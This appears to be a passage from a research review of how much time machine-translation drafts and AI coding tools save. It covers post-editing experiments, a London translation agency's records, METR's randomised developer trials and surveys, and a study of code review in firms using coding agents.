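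Differences between post-editors can also hide small differences between systems. Each Czech system's eight documents went to eight different post-editors, so a system could look slow because its drafts went to slow post-editors. Large differences in quality are easier to detect. In all six languages in *DivEMT*, Google Translate scored well above mBART-50 and its drafts were faster to post-edit.

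BLEU scores are a poor guide to how much time post-editing will save in a given language. Google Translate had its highest BLEU score in Vietnamese, where it saved the least time, and its lowest in Dutch, where the saving was among the largest. BLEU scores are not directly comparable across languages, so a higher score in one language doesn't necessarily mean a better draft.

The human translation in the Czech experiment suggests how much time a very good draft could save. Post-editors spent 3.2 seconds a word on it, 47 percent less than they spent translating from scratch. They did not know that a person had written it, and they still checked it and made changes. Most of the Hindi translators saved more with machine drafts, so 47 percent is not a universal limit, but they were also slower at translating from scratch.

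### Drafts from large language models

In *Extending CREAMT*, Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues (2025) timed four literary translators working from English into Italian on excerpts from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*. Each translator did one of the text's four parts from scratch and post-edited the other three, each drafted by a different language model: GPT-4, the older GPT-3.5, and Mistral-7B, a small open model with extra training on literary translations.

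| Draft | Total minutes | Time saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 116 | – |
| GPT-4 | 64 | 44% |
| Mistral-7B with literary training | 87 | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 120 | −4% |

The paper describes translation from scratch as the slowest method, but its figures show that post-editing GPT-3.5 took slightly longer. Yet of the three models, GPT-3.5 produced the drafts that needed the fewest changes, as measured by edit distance over the whole text.

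These results are too limited to establish a general saving. Only one person worked on each part of the book under each condition, so a difficult passage or a slow translator could change the total considerably. One of the four translators made far fewer changes to the GPT drafts than the others did, and Castaldo and colleagues suggest this person may have done lighter post-editing. The software also let translators read the texts before the timer started, which could have made the saving look bigger than it was.

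The models are also out of date. *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026) cites several evaluations in which language models approached or surpassed human quality when translating single sentences. But the research it cites to show that post-editing makes human translation more efficient dates from 2020 to 2022, before these models came into general use. Evidence on how long people take to correct drafts has not kept up with changes in the quality of those drafts.

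The published experiments do not show that savings have grown over time, because their translators, languages and texts differed too much. Statistical drafts saved 43 percent at Autodesk, neural drafts saved between 3 and 63 percent in the later experiments, and GPT-4 drafts saved 44 percent. No good study compares current language models with translation from scratch.

Some indirect evidence suggests that better models save more time. In the novel experiment, the same translators saved more time with neural drafts than with statistical ones. Google Translate saved more than mBART-50 in every language of *DivEMT*, and GPT-4 saved more than GPT-3.5 on the Atwood excerpts. Today's drafts might therefore save more than those in the older experiments. But this is uncertain, because the systems with the best scores in the Czech results were not consistently faster to post-edit.

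### Comparing ways of post-editing

Some researchers have recently studied how to make post-editing faster. In *CHORUS*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a translation tool with 30 licensed English–Chinese translators. The tool has seven AI agents, each of which suggests changes to one aspect of a draft, such as accuracy, terminology or style. It also records the translator's edits and uses them to adjust later suggestions.

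The translators worked on sentences from literature, news, social media and speech. They started from GPT-5.3 drafts in both conditions, using the new tool in one and the ordinary GPT-5.3 chat website in the other. The new tool reduced working time by 34 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 23 to 43 percent), and automatic quality scores were slightly higher. The timer left out idle periods, so it may have missed some thinking time.

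The 34 percent saving is relative to post-editing with a chatbot, which can itself be slow. Translators told Wang and colleagues that chatbots often rewrite everything at once, so the translators have to recheck the whole sentence. The experiment did not include translation from scratch, but it shows that the tool can change editing time by about as much as a machine draft did in some of the earlier experiments.

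A simpler way to help is to mark the words that are most likely to be wrong. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, tested this with 42 professionals, of whom 24 did the timed work. Half of these worked from English into Italian and half into Dutch. They all post-edited neural translations of medical abstracts and social media posts, with three people per language in each of four conditions:

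- no marking
- marking by a system that had learned from human error annotations
- marking where the translation system itself was uncertain
- marking of words that at least two of three earlier post-editors had changed

None of the three kinds of marking consistently made people faster. Translators who were faster than others in a preliminary test remained faster, whichever kind of marking they had. A statistical model explained 93 percent of the variation in editing time when it accounted for the translator and the passage, and 41 percent when it did not.

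The effect of the markings differed by language and type of text. They significantly increased speed for Italian but made little difference for Dutch. The Italian translators also changed more than twice as much of the text when they had markings, while the Dutch translators changed about a third less. Sarti and colleagues also compared each translator's speed with markings to their own speed on a later set of similar texts without them. On medical abstracts, two-thirds of the translators were slower with markings, and some took twice as long. On social media posts, two-thirds were faster, by up to three times.

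This may be because the marked words required different kinds of work. A translator may have to look up a doubtful medical term, but can often fix an awkward phrase in a social media post easily. In a questionnaire, most translators said that the markings did not make them more productive, and some found them distracting. QE4PE compares only different kinds of post-editing, so it can't show whether any of the translators would have been faster working from scratch.

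## One agency's records: 90 million words translated or post-edited

The experiments that compared neural drafts with translation from scratch had at most 18 translators each. Terribile, a translation researcher at the University of Manchester, analysed a much larger set of data from the everyday work of TranslateMedia, a London translation agency. Between January 2019 and June 2021, 879 linguists in 11 language pairs translated 66 million words from scratch and post-edited 24 million. Post-editing took about 40 percent less time on average, but in four language pairs it saved little or nothing. The agency's managers chose which texts to post-edit, so some of the difference may come from the texts rather than the machine drafts.

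### What the software recorded

Two people worked on every text at TranslateMedia. The first translated it or post-edited a neural machine translation, and the second revised the result. The agency asked for the highest possible quality from both translation and post-editing because clients were going to publish the texts, most of which were marketing copy. Translation memory was available for both kinds of work. Most post-editors (92 percent) also translated from scratch, but most translators never post-edited, so the average speeds for translation and post-editing come from partly different people.

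The agency's software calculated speed by dividing the number of words in the source text by the time the linguist spent in the program. If the linguist was inactive for more than two minutes, the software deducted the whole pause. This removed breaks, but also longer periods spent researching or reading the client's instructions. Some records were wrong because of technical faults or because linguists had worked offline.

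Leaving out research time can make the percentage saved look too high or too low. Suppose the software records 100 minutes for translating a text from scratch and 60 for post-editing it, a saving of 40 percent. If both also took 20 minutes of unrecorded research, the real times are 120 and 80 minutes and the saving is 33 percent. If only translating from scratch took the extra 20 minutes, the saving is 50 percent.

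The speeds also appear to include words that nobody translated. The software locked exact matches from the translation memory so linguists couldn't edit them, but these words were still part of the source text. A repetitive text will therefore seem quick to translate, with or without a machine draft.

### Savings by language

Post-editors processed 66 percent more words per hour than people translating from scratch, so they spent 40 percent less time per word. The gain was largest from English into French, where speed rose by 130 percent and time per word fell by 57 percent. From English into Swedish, speed fell by 7 percent, so post-editing took about 8 percent longer.

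Terribile also gives the 25th and 75th percentile speeds for each language pair. A quarter of jobs were slower than the first figure and a quarter were faster than the second. The table compares speeds at the same percentile, so slow jobs are not compared with fast ones.

| Language pair | Words per hour from scratch | Words per hour post-editing | Time saving, slow jobs | Time saving, fast jobs |
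|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 320–680 | 800–1,610 | 60% | 58% |
| French to English | 270–710 | 740–1,150 | 64% | 38% |
| English to Italian | 290–720 | 500–1,420 | 42% | 49% |
| English to Spanish | 350–890 | 650–1,470 | 46% | 39% |
| English to German | 310–750 | 480–1,310 | 35% | 43% |
| English to Dutch | 440–1,010 | 680–1,740 | 35% | 42% |
| English to Danish | 530–1,420 | 810–1,800 | 35% | 21% |
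| English to Portuguese | 330–710 | 390–750 | 15% | 5% |
| English to Finnish | 470–910 | 490–980 | 4% | 7% |
| English to Polish | 270–870 | 290–860 | 7% | −1% |
| English to Swedish | 780–2,080 | 550–2,070 | −42% | 0% |
| All pairs | 330–820 | 530–1,440 | 38% | 43% |

The four pairs with the smallest savings (Portuguese, Finnish, Polish and Swedish) account for a fifth of all post-edited words. *DivEMT* suggests that post-editing saves more time in languages related to English, but Swedish doesn't fit that explanation. It is about as close to English as Danish, where post-editing did save time. Post-editing may have helped less in Swedish because the translators were already very fast. Even their slow jobs from scratch ran at 780 words an hour, faster than the fast jobs in French, German or Italian. Terribile suggests that the quality of the machine translation and the habits of individual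 linguists also differed between languages.

### The English–Polish outliers

From English into Polish, post-editing was 18 percent faster on average, a time saving of 15 percent. Terribile then recalculated the averages without outliers. A standard rule excluded any job that fell below the 25th percentile or above the 75th by more than one and a half times the distance between the two percentiles. Without the outliers, post-editing averaged 520 words an hour and translation from scratch 544, so post-editing was 4 percent slower.

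The outliers made up 11 percent of the Polish post-editing jobs and averaged 2,522 words an hour. Terribile examined three of them. The fastest was recorded at 9,721 words an hour. Somebody reading at 330 words a minute, which is fast but normal, could read both the original and the translation at 9,900 words an hour, but would have no time to change anything. This post-editor had changed about 20 percent of the text, so the record was almost certainly wrong. The other two jobs, at 2,378 and 1,709 words an hour, could have been genuine, but Terribile couldn't tell even after checking the translation memory, the edits and the client's instructions.

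The article's conclusion that post-editing reduced speed in 89 percent of tasks is an overstatement. The 89 percent is the share of post-editing jobs left after excluding outliers. These jobs were slower on average, but many were fast. A quarter of all Polish post-editing jobs were done at 860 words an hour or more, and fewer than half of those were outliers.

The rule also removed only fast jobs. Its lower limit for Polish post-editing is below zero, so even a job at ten words an hour would count as normal, and any errors among the slow records stay in the average. The percentiles are a better guide because a few extreme jobs barely affect them. They suggest that post-editing into Polish had an effect between a saving of 7 percent and a loss of 1 percent.

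Across all languages, excluding the outliers lowers the average speed by 13 percent for translation from scratch but by only 7 percent for post-editing. This raises the speed gain from post-editing from 66 percent to about 77 percent, a time saving of 44 percent.

### Averaging speeds

Even if every record is correct, an average of speeds can overstate the time saved. Suppose a translator can translate two 1,000-word texts from scratch at 500 words an hour. With machine drafts, the translator works at 1,200 words an hour on the first text, because the draft is good, and at 400 on the second, because the draft is poor.

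| | From scratch | Post-editing |
|---|---|---|
| First text | 2 h | 50 min |
| Second text | 2 h | 2 h 30 min |
| Total time | 4 h | 3 h 20 min |
| Average of the two speeds | 500 words per hour | 800 words per hour |
| Time saving implied by average speed | – | 38% |
| Actual time saving | – | 17% |

The average gives both texts equal weight, although the poor draft takes three-quarters of the post-editing time. Dividing all 2,000 words by the total time gives the right speed, 600 words an hour. Averaging speeds exaggerates the benefit of post-editing when speeds vary more with machine drafts than without them.

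At TranslateMedia, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentile speeds was 87 percent larger for post-editing than for translation. But post-editing was also 66 percent faster, so its speed varied only slightly more in proportion. The time savings at the two percentiles were 38 and 43 percent, which also suggests that averaging didn't distort the overall figure much.

Very slow jobs are a greater source of uncertainty, since they add many hours to the total but hardly change the average speed. Terribile converted the speeds into hours per 1,000 words and found a standard deviation of 11.1 hours for post-editing and 8.4 for translation from scratch. A few extremely slow jobs must account for most of this variation, because the middle half of jobs differed by less than two hours per 1,000 words. Dividing total words by total hours would show how much these jobs matter, but Terribile reports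 averages per job, in which a job of 100 words counts as much as one of 10,000.

### Why revision was faster

The second linguist also worked an average of 38 percent faster on post-edited texts, which cut revision time by 28 percent. This surprised Terribile, because the agency set the same quality standard and paid revisers the same for both kinds of text. Terribile suggests that post-edited texts may have needed fewer corrections, perhaps because the originals were easier to translate, or that some revisers may have regarded post-editing as an inferior service and checked it less carefully.

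The Czech experiment by Zouhar and colleagues used the same originals for translation from scratch and for post-editing. Seventeen reviewers then revised the texts without knowing which had started from machine drafts. They spent 3.4 seconds a word on texts translated from scratch and, averaged over the 13 translation systems, 3.3 seconds on post-edited ones. They found somewhat more serious errors in the texts translated from scratch, but this made almost no difference to their speed. The faster revision at TranslateMedia was therefore probably due more to easier originals or less careful checking than to post-editing itself. The Czech evidence is thin, though, because only eight documents were translations from scratch.

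Revisers' beliefs about the source of a translation can affect their work. Li and Daems (2025), in *Does the perceived source of a translation (NMT vs. HT) impact student revision quality?*, describe an earlier experiment in which researchers misled professional translators about whether a person or a machine had produced a translation. The translators changed and improved machine translations most when they thought a person had written them.

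Li and Daems had 16 students revise Chinese–English translations and guess whether each was human or machine work. They scored the revisions on a scale where 1 meant the student had corrected every error and introduced none. For a news text translated by a person, the four students who guessed correctly averaged 0.20, and the four who thought it was machine work averaged 0.04. For a literary text translated by machine, the averages were almost the same whatever the students believed (0.30 and 0.29). These results make it plausible that TranslateMedia's revisers checked less carefully, but those revisers worked on texts that a professional had already corrected.

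Some revisers at the agency may not have compared the translation with the original at all. In Danish, a quarter of revision jobs ran at more than 10,000 words an hour, whether or not the text had been post-edited. Someone reading both texts at 330 words a minute could not work that fast, though locked matches and faulty records could explain some of these speeds.

### Translation and revision together

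A client who pays for both translation and revision needs to know the total time. The table uses an invented text of 6,000 words, which one person translates from scratch at 600 words an hour and another revises at 2,500. The second column applies TranslateMedia's average savings to both stages. The third assumes that post-edited text takes as long to revise as any other text.

| | From scratch | Post-editing, faster revision | Post-editing, normal revision |
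|---|---|---|---|
| Translation or post-editing | 600 min | 360 min | 360 min |
| Revision | 144 min | 104 min | 144 min |
| Total | 744 min | 464 min | 504 min |
| Time saving | – | 38% | 32% |

If the revisers save those 40 minutes by checking less carefully, the real saving is closer to 32 percent, and the faster process may leave more errors in the text.

The saving can be much smaller. In the Czech experiment, translation from scratch took 9.4 seconds a word over both stages combined and post-editing took 9.2 seconds, a difference of 2 percent.

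### How managers chose the texts

TranslateMedia's managers decided with each client whether to use post-editing, based on the client's needs and how well machine translation worked for the language and subject. The post-edited texts were therefore ones that suited post-editing, and they may also have been quicker to translate from scratch.

Kosmaczewska and Train (2019), who both worked at the agency, describe one such decision in *Application of Post-Edited Machine Translation in Fashion eCommerce*. The fashion retailer Topshop had been sending the agency product descriptions for translation into German since 2011. The descriptions were 20 to 100 words long and followed the same structure, and the translation memory had grown to more than two million words. In 2016 the agency switched them to post-editing because they were well structured and often repetitive.

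The same translators stayed on as post-editors, so they already knew the brand and its style. They reached 787 words an hour with a statistical system and at least 1,000 after the agency adopted a neural one in 2018. Kosmaczewska and Train write that all of them post-edited faster than they had translated from scratch, but don't give the earlier speed.

The agency's choice of which texts to post-edit could by itself produce much of an apparent 40 percent saving. For example, translators might translate product descriptions from scratch at 800 words an hour but average only 530 on the agency's other texts. If machine drafts raise the speed for product descriptions to 900 words an hour, they cut translation time by 11 percent. But if the agency post-edits all its product descriptions and compares that speed with the 530-word average for texts translated from scratch, the saving appears to be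 41 percent.

Post-editing jobs at TranslateMedia differed from jobs translated from scratch in both length and language. French-to-English jobs averaged about 10,500 words when post-edited and about 2,000 when translated from scratch. Danish and Swedish, the two languages in which translators were fastest from scratch, made up 10 percent of post-editing jobs but less than 6 percent of jobs translated from scratch. This difference in languages would slightly raise the measured overall gain from post-editing even if machine drafts had no effect.

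Terribile acknowledges that controlling for such differences was impossible without an experimental design. Even an agency that chose its texts in the same way could save less than 40 percent, since the records don't show how long the post-edited texts would have taken to translate from scratch. The smaller experiments are better evidence of how much the machine drafts themselves help, because they compared both methods on the same or similar texts.

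### Edit distance and time

Terribile also tested whether linguists worked more slowly when they made more changes, using Kendall's tau, a correlation based on rankings. A tau of −1 means the more heavily edited of any two jobs is always the slower one, and 0 means no relationship. The last column of the table converts tau into the share of pairs, ignoring ties, in which the more heavily edited job was slower, so 50 percent is no better than guessing.

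| Changes counted | Tau | More heavily edited job was slower |
|---|---|---|
| Post-editor's changes to the machine draft | −0.37 | 68% |
| The same, plus translation memory matches and repetitions | −0.19 | 60% |
| Reviser's changes to a translation from scratch | −0.40 | 70% |
| Reviser's changes to a post-edited text | −0.40 | 70% |

If an agency judged which of two jobs had taken longer per word by how much the machine draft was changed, it would be wrong about a third of the time. The relationship between editing and time is weaker when translation memory matches are included, possibly because linguists couldn't edit the locked matches. With matches included, there was no significant relationship in Finnish or Swedish, and in Polish the more heavily edited jobs were very slightly faster.

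Tau is usually smaller than an ordinary correlation. For normally distributed data, a tau of 0.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55, the same as in the Hindi experiment. TranslateMedia's speeds are not normally distributed, so the match is only approximate.

Edit distance is a much better measure of typing than of time. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, analysed the work of five professionals who had post-edited 1,047 passages from English into Spanish. Edit distance correlated at 0.82 to 0.91 with keystrokes, depending on the translator, but only at 0.55 to 0.73 with editing time. Other researchers have looked for better ways to predict editing time. *Time Is Effort* cites a study of how long translators take to correct each type of error, which a count of changed characters does not measure.

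Devatine and Abraham also tested edit distance outside translation. Four accounting experts each corrected the same 200 answers a language model had written to accounting questions. The correlation between edit distance and time was 0.68. Ordinary edit distance treats a pasted paragraph as hundreds of changed characters, although pasting takes seconds, so Devatine and Abraham devised a measure that counts a moved or copied block as roughly one change. Its correlation with time was 0.81 when it also took into account text copied from the reference answers. For the Spanish translations, it did no better than ordinary edit distance.

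The accounting correlations are probably higher than they would be in normal work. Longer answers take more time to read and leave more to change, which strengthens the link between edits and time. Terribile's measures account for length. The experts also had a correct reference answer to each question. An accountant without one would have to spend time looking up the rules, and edit distance doesn't measure that time.

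## METR's trials of developers working with and without AI

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned which tasks software developers could use AI for, whereas managers at TranslateMedia chose which texts to post-edit. In early 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the developers believed it had sped them up. A second trial later that year suggested that AI saved time, but so many developers disliked working without it that METR considers the data unreliable. The 19 percent figure is therefore out of date, and METR has no reliable figure to replace it. The first trial is still strong evidence of how badly people can misjudge the time AI saves them.

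### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 developers who worked on open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and help to improve) that they already knew well. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years and made about 1,500 changes to it. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and most had strict quality standards. One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in the programming language JavaScript.

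The developers listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid generative AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden, averaging two hours per task. METR paid them $150 an hour.

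When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and an agent that can edit files and run commands. The usual models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before, so METR gave everyone basic training.

Developers recorded their active working time on each task, including time spent on changes after a colleague had reviewed their pull request (the set of code changes they submitted for approval). They did not count the time the pull request spent waiting in a queue or the colleague's time.

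Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (95 percent confidence interval: 2 to 39 percent longer). The raw averages differed by 34 percent, but the tasks in the AI condition happened to be somewhat bigger by the developers' own estimates, and Becker and colleagues adjusted for this. Three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI. Faulty timekeeping is unlikely to explain the result. On tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 25 percent based on the length of the recordings and 24 percent based on the developers' own records.

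Earlier experiments had found that AI tools cut working time by 21 to 56 percent, but their participants worked on assigned exercises. Participants in the experiment with the largest reduction built a very basic web server, which probably resembled many examples in the model's training data. Becker and colleagues instead studied developers doing real work on old, complicated code.

### How much time went on review

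To see how developers spent their time, Becker and colleagues had people label the activity in screen recordings, to within about ten seconds. They kept 74 recordings totaling 84 hours, including 44 of tasks with AI allowed. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They were also idle somewhat more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9 percent of their time, and waiting for the AI took about 4 percent.

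Review alone therefore can't explain the slowdown. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. Reviewing and cleaning up the output would take nine percent of the 119 minutes, or about 11 minutes, so the task would still take about 108 minutes without that work. This calculation is rough because the slowdown is uncertain and the labelled recordings were mostly of shorter tasks.

The 9 percent probably leaves out some of the checking, because running tests had its own label and a developer who tests AI-written code is also checking it. The share is also low because these developers asked AI for help with only parts of a task and did the rest themselves, while a post-editor starts from a draft of the whole text. In 16 percent of the recorded tasks with AI allowed, the developers did not prompt an AI model.

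Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-written code, all said they had to change it, and 56 percent often made major changes. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the suggestions in Cursor. A rejected suggestion can still take a lot of time, since the developer may read it, test it and try to repair it before giving up. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then deleted all the changes and wrote the code by hand.

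These figures describe how the developers reviewed AI output. The trial randomised access to AI, which affects prompting, waiting and distraction as well as checking. METR didn't ask any group to check the output less closely, so the results don't show whether lighter review would have saved time or how many more errors it would have let through.

The finished code seemed about equally good whether or not AI was allowed. After a colleague's review, developers spent on average another 15 minutes on tasks where AI was allowed and another 9 on the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. If colleagues also took longer to review AI-written code, the measured slowdown understates the total extra effort. Any such extra review time matters more in firms where agents write much of the code and colleagues have to approve it.

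### Why AI slowed the developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found some evidence for five, unclear evidence for nine and evidence against six. They warn that comparisons between smaller groups of tasks are only suggestive, because the study had too few tasks to test so many explanations properly.

One of the five factors is that the developers knew their projects very well. They lost more time on the kinds of tasks they had often done before and on tasks they could complete from memory. But one developer with an unfamiliar task estimated that it would have taken three hours longer without AI. Similarly, in the translation studies, the people who work fastest from scratch tend to gain least from a draft.

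Three other factors concern the quality of the AI's output. The tools were unreliable, performed badly on very large projects, and lacked information the developers had never written down. One developer said a line had to stay because of an unusual case involving older versions, information the model had no access to. Another compared the AI to a new contributor who makes edits in the wrong place.

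The fifth is overconfidence. Since AI was optional, a developer who noticed that it was wasting time could have stopped using it, and the two conditions would then have taken about equally long. But the developers expected it to help, so they kept using it.

Becker and colleagues could not determine whether some developers accepted working more slowly with AI because it was easier. Some developers said AI reduced the effort, while others noticed no difference. After the trial, 69 percent kept using Cursor.

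METR's researchers were unsure how much practice mattered. The slowdown with AI was about the same throughout developers' first 50 hours of using Cursor. The only developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked faster with AI, but one person is weak evidence, and that developer may have become slower at working without AI after relying on it.

The evidence went against several simpler objections to the finding. Most developers used leading models of the time. Developers who used similar editors in both conditions were still 24 percent slower with AI, so an unfamiliar editor was not the main cause of the slowdown. Of 54 recordings of tasks where AI was forbidden, only three showed developers using it.

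Becker and colleagues did not claim that AI slowed most developers down. They thought it could save a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and that better models might soon help even the experts they studied. A year later, METR reported in its *Notes*, a list of short research updates, that project maintainers would reject about half of the pull requests that recent agents wrote for a standard set of programming problems, even though the code passed the automatic tests. Somebody still has to read such code before accepting it.

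### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had started to use coding agents, AI systems that write and change code over many steps with little human input. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results. The trial included 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code collections, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR again chose at random which tasks they could use AI for.

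| Trial and group | Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates are savings, but both intervals include a slowdown of up to 9 percent. The +19 and −18 percent results are also not directly comparable, because only ten of the original 16 developers returned, and they may have been those most willing to do some of their work without AI.

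Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns that people cite the follow-up as proof of an 18 percent boost in productivity, a claim METR does not make. The figure is a reduction in time, which would correspond to a 22 percent gain in throughput, and it applies to only ten people. The new developers, who were the large majority, saved much less.

### Developers who will not work without AI

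METR thinks the follow-up probably understates the time saved, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted (METR, 2026). More developers than before were unwilling to do half of their work without AI, even for pay, so the trial missed some of the people who expected the most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers who did take part said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, because there was an even chance of having to do them by hand.

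Leaving out a few such tasks can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer submits ten tasks that take two hours each by hand, and AI cuts the time for each by 4 percent. The developer withholds an eleventh task, which takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Across all eleven tasks, AI reduces the total from 40 hours to 21.2, a saving of 47 percent. METR's method, which averages proportional changes instead of comparing total hours, would give about 22 percent. Without the eleventh task, both methods give 4 percent.

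In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the outside analyst TFD (2026) tried to estimate the size of this effect from METR's data. TFD calculated an average time saving of 6 percent across all developers. The saving was 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5 percent on the rest. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25 percent.

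TFD then assumed that half of the relevant tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains in the data. This raised the overall saving to about 20 percent. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large gain, and does not present the figure as a best guess. But the true saving could be higher, because AI may help more with the withheld tasks than with any the developers submitted.

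Some developers also did not finish all the tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers gave up on the longest tasks, the completed ones would make working without AI look faster than it was.

Coding agents made developers' working time harder to record, because developers often did other work while an agent was running. A developer might hand over a task that would take an hour by hand, spend 20 minutes on instructions and checking, and do unrelated work during the 40 minutes the agent is running. Counting only the 20 minutes gives a saving of 67 percent, while counting the whole hour gives none. The shorter time is the right measure of human effort, but it is hard to log when a developer is switching between several agents.

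Other problems make the direction of the error less certain. Some developers said they chose different tasks when they had agents, and some said the quality of the finished work differed, for example in how many tests they wrote. Developers who are used to AI may also have become slower without it, which would make the tools look more helpful than they would for someone still used to working without them. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR thinks the trial understates the gain, which is plausible given how many people withheld tasks, but the data can't confirm it.

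METR is considering several other designs. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but even more developers might refuse to join. METR could also give everyone the same task, so that nobody can choose one that suits the tools.

### A pilot comparing two models

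METR tried a fixed task in a pilot published on 30 November 2026 as *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means giving an existing AI model further training. METR randomly assigned them to use either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both from the AI company Anthropic.

Developers using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in the full eight hours. The newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast, saving 45 percent of their active time. Because everyone had an AI model and the same task, the design avoids the problems of developers refusing to work without AI and withholding tasks.

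The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't show how long the work would take without AI. Compared with working by hand, Fable 5 saved more than 45 percent of the time if Opus 4.6 also saved time on this task, but less, or possibly nothing, if Opus 4.6 slowed people down. The result does suggest that a figure measured with one model can be out of date when the next one arrives, which is a good reason not to apply the 2025 slowdown to current tools.

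It also provides little evidence about review, because participants could quickly see whether a change had helped by measuring the script's running time. Checking is likely to take longer when there is no such score and someone has to read the code.

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from company figures that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. Others at METR disagree with the analysis.

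The 2025 trial is a reason for caution about that assumption. When developers were allowed to use AI, they wrote 47 percent more lines of code per hour they had expected the task to take without it, but they took longer to finish. The difference in the amount of code could be due to chance.

### What developers believed about their own speed

In the 2025 trial, every group METR asked for an estimate on average expected AI to help. The table compares these estimates with the measured result.

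| Estimate | Change in task time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, beforehand | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts, beforehand | −38% |
| Developers, before each task | −24% |
| Developers, after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

Many hours of using AI tools barely changed the developers' belief that the tools saved them time. They thought a task that would take 100 minutes without AI had taken 80 with it, when it had taken 119.

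The developers made this mistake even though the measured result came from their own time records. They also forecast fairly well how long each task would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between expected and actual times. It was harder for them to judge how long a task would have taken under the other condition, because each developer did a given task only once. They were at least partly right about where AI would be useful, since it did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected the largest savings.

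METR (2025) says it considered presenting only the gap between AI's expected and actual effects, without stressing that the developers had become slower. The gap has proved the more lasting result, since it depends less directly on how good the tools were in early 2025.

Surveys now supply much of the evidence on newer tools. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would save 67 percent of their time. When METR asked instead about the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much with AI, depending on the wording of the question.

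How much AI speeds up tasks can differ from how much value it adds, because people take on extra work once it becomes quick to do. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of some data. Building it by hand would have taken much longer, but the researcher might not have built it at all without AI, in which case AI did not save those hours.

Some evidence suggests that the answers are too high. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven respondents gave answers of ten times or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could examine public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The sample may also favour enthusiasts, because only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded.

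These answers can't be corrected by subtracting the 2025 error of 40 percentage points, which would reduce a reported saving of 67 percent to 27 percent. Nobody knows whether people misjudge today's agents by the same amount, or in the same direction. The translators and journalists in one earlier experiment underestimated how much machine drafts helped them.

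## Code review in firms that adopted coding agents

The developers in METR's trials checked most of the AI's output themselves. In a firm, a colleague usually has to approve the code as well, so an agent can save the author time but take up more of the reviewer's. In the largest study of firms that adopted coding agents, engineers wrote 44 percent more lines of code after adoption but finished only about 14 percent more tasks, and even that gain is uncertain. The firms also needed less labour than before to write code and more to review it.

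### How the study compared firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. The August version covers 718 firms and about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026. The data contain 300 million events, including code changes on GitHub, where programmers store and review code, and tasks in Jira, a project management program. Jellyfish also records when people use the AI tools GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

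Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November. According to Woodruff's summary in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), the new version covers 655 firms and 445 million events, with data up to August 2026.

Both versions use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares firms that adopted AI early with firms that adopted it later or not at all. Suppose two firms each produce 100 pull requests a week. One adopts agents in March and the other waits until December. By the summer, the first produces 140 a week and the second 110. The second firm's increase of 10 is an estimate of how much the first would have grown without agents, so the estimated effect of agents is the remaining 30 pull requests a week.

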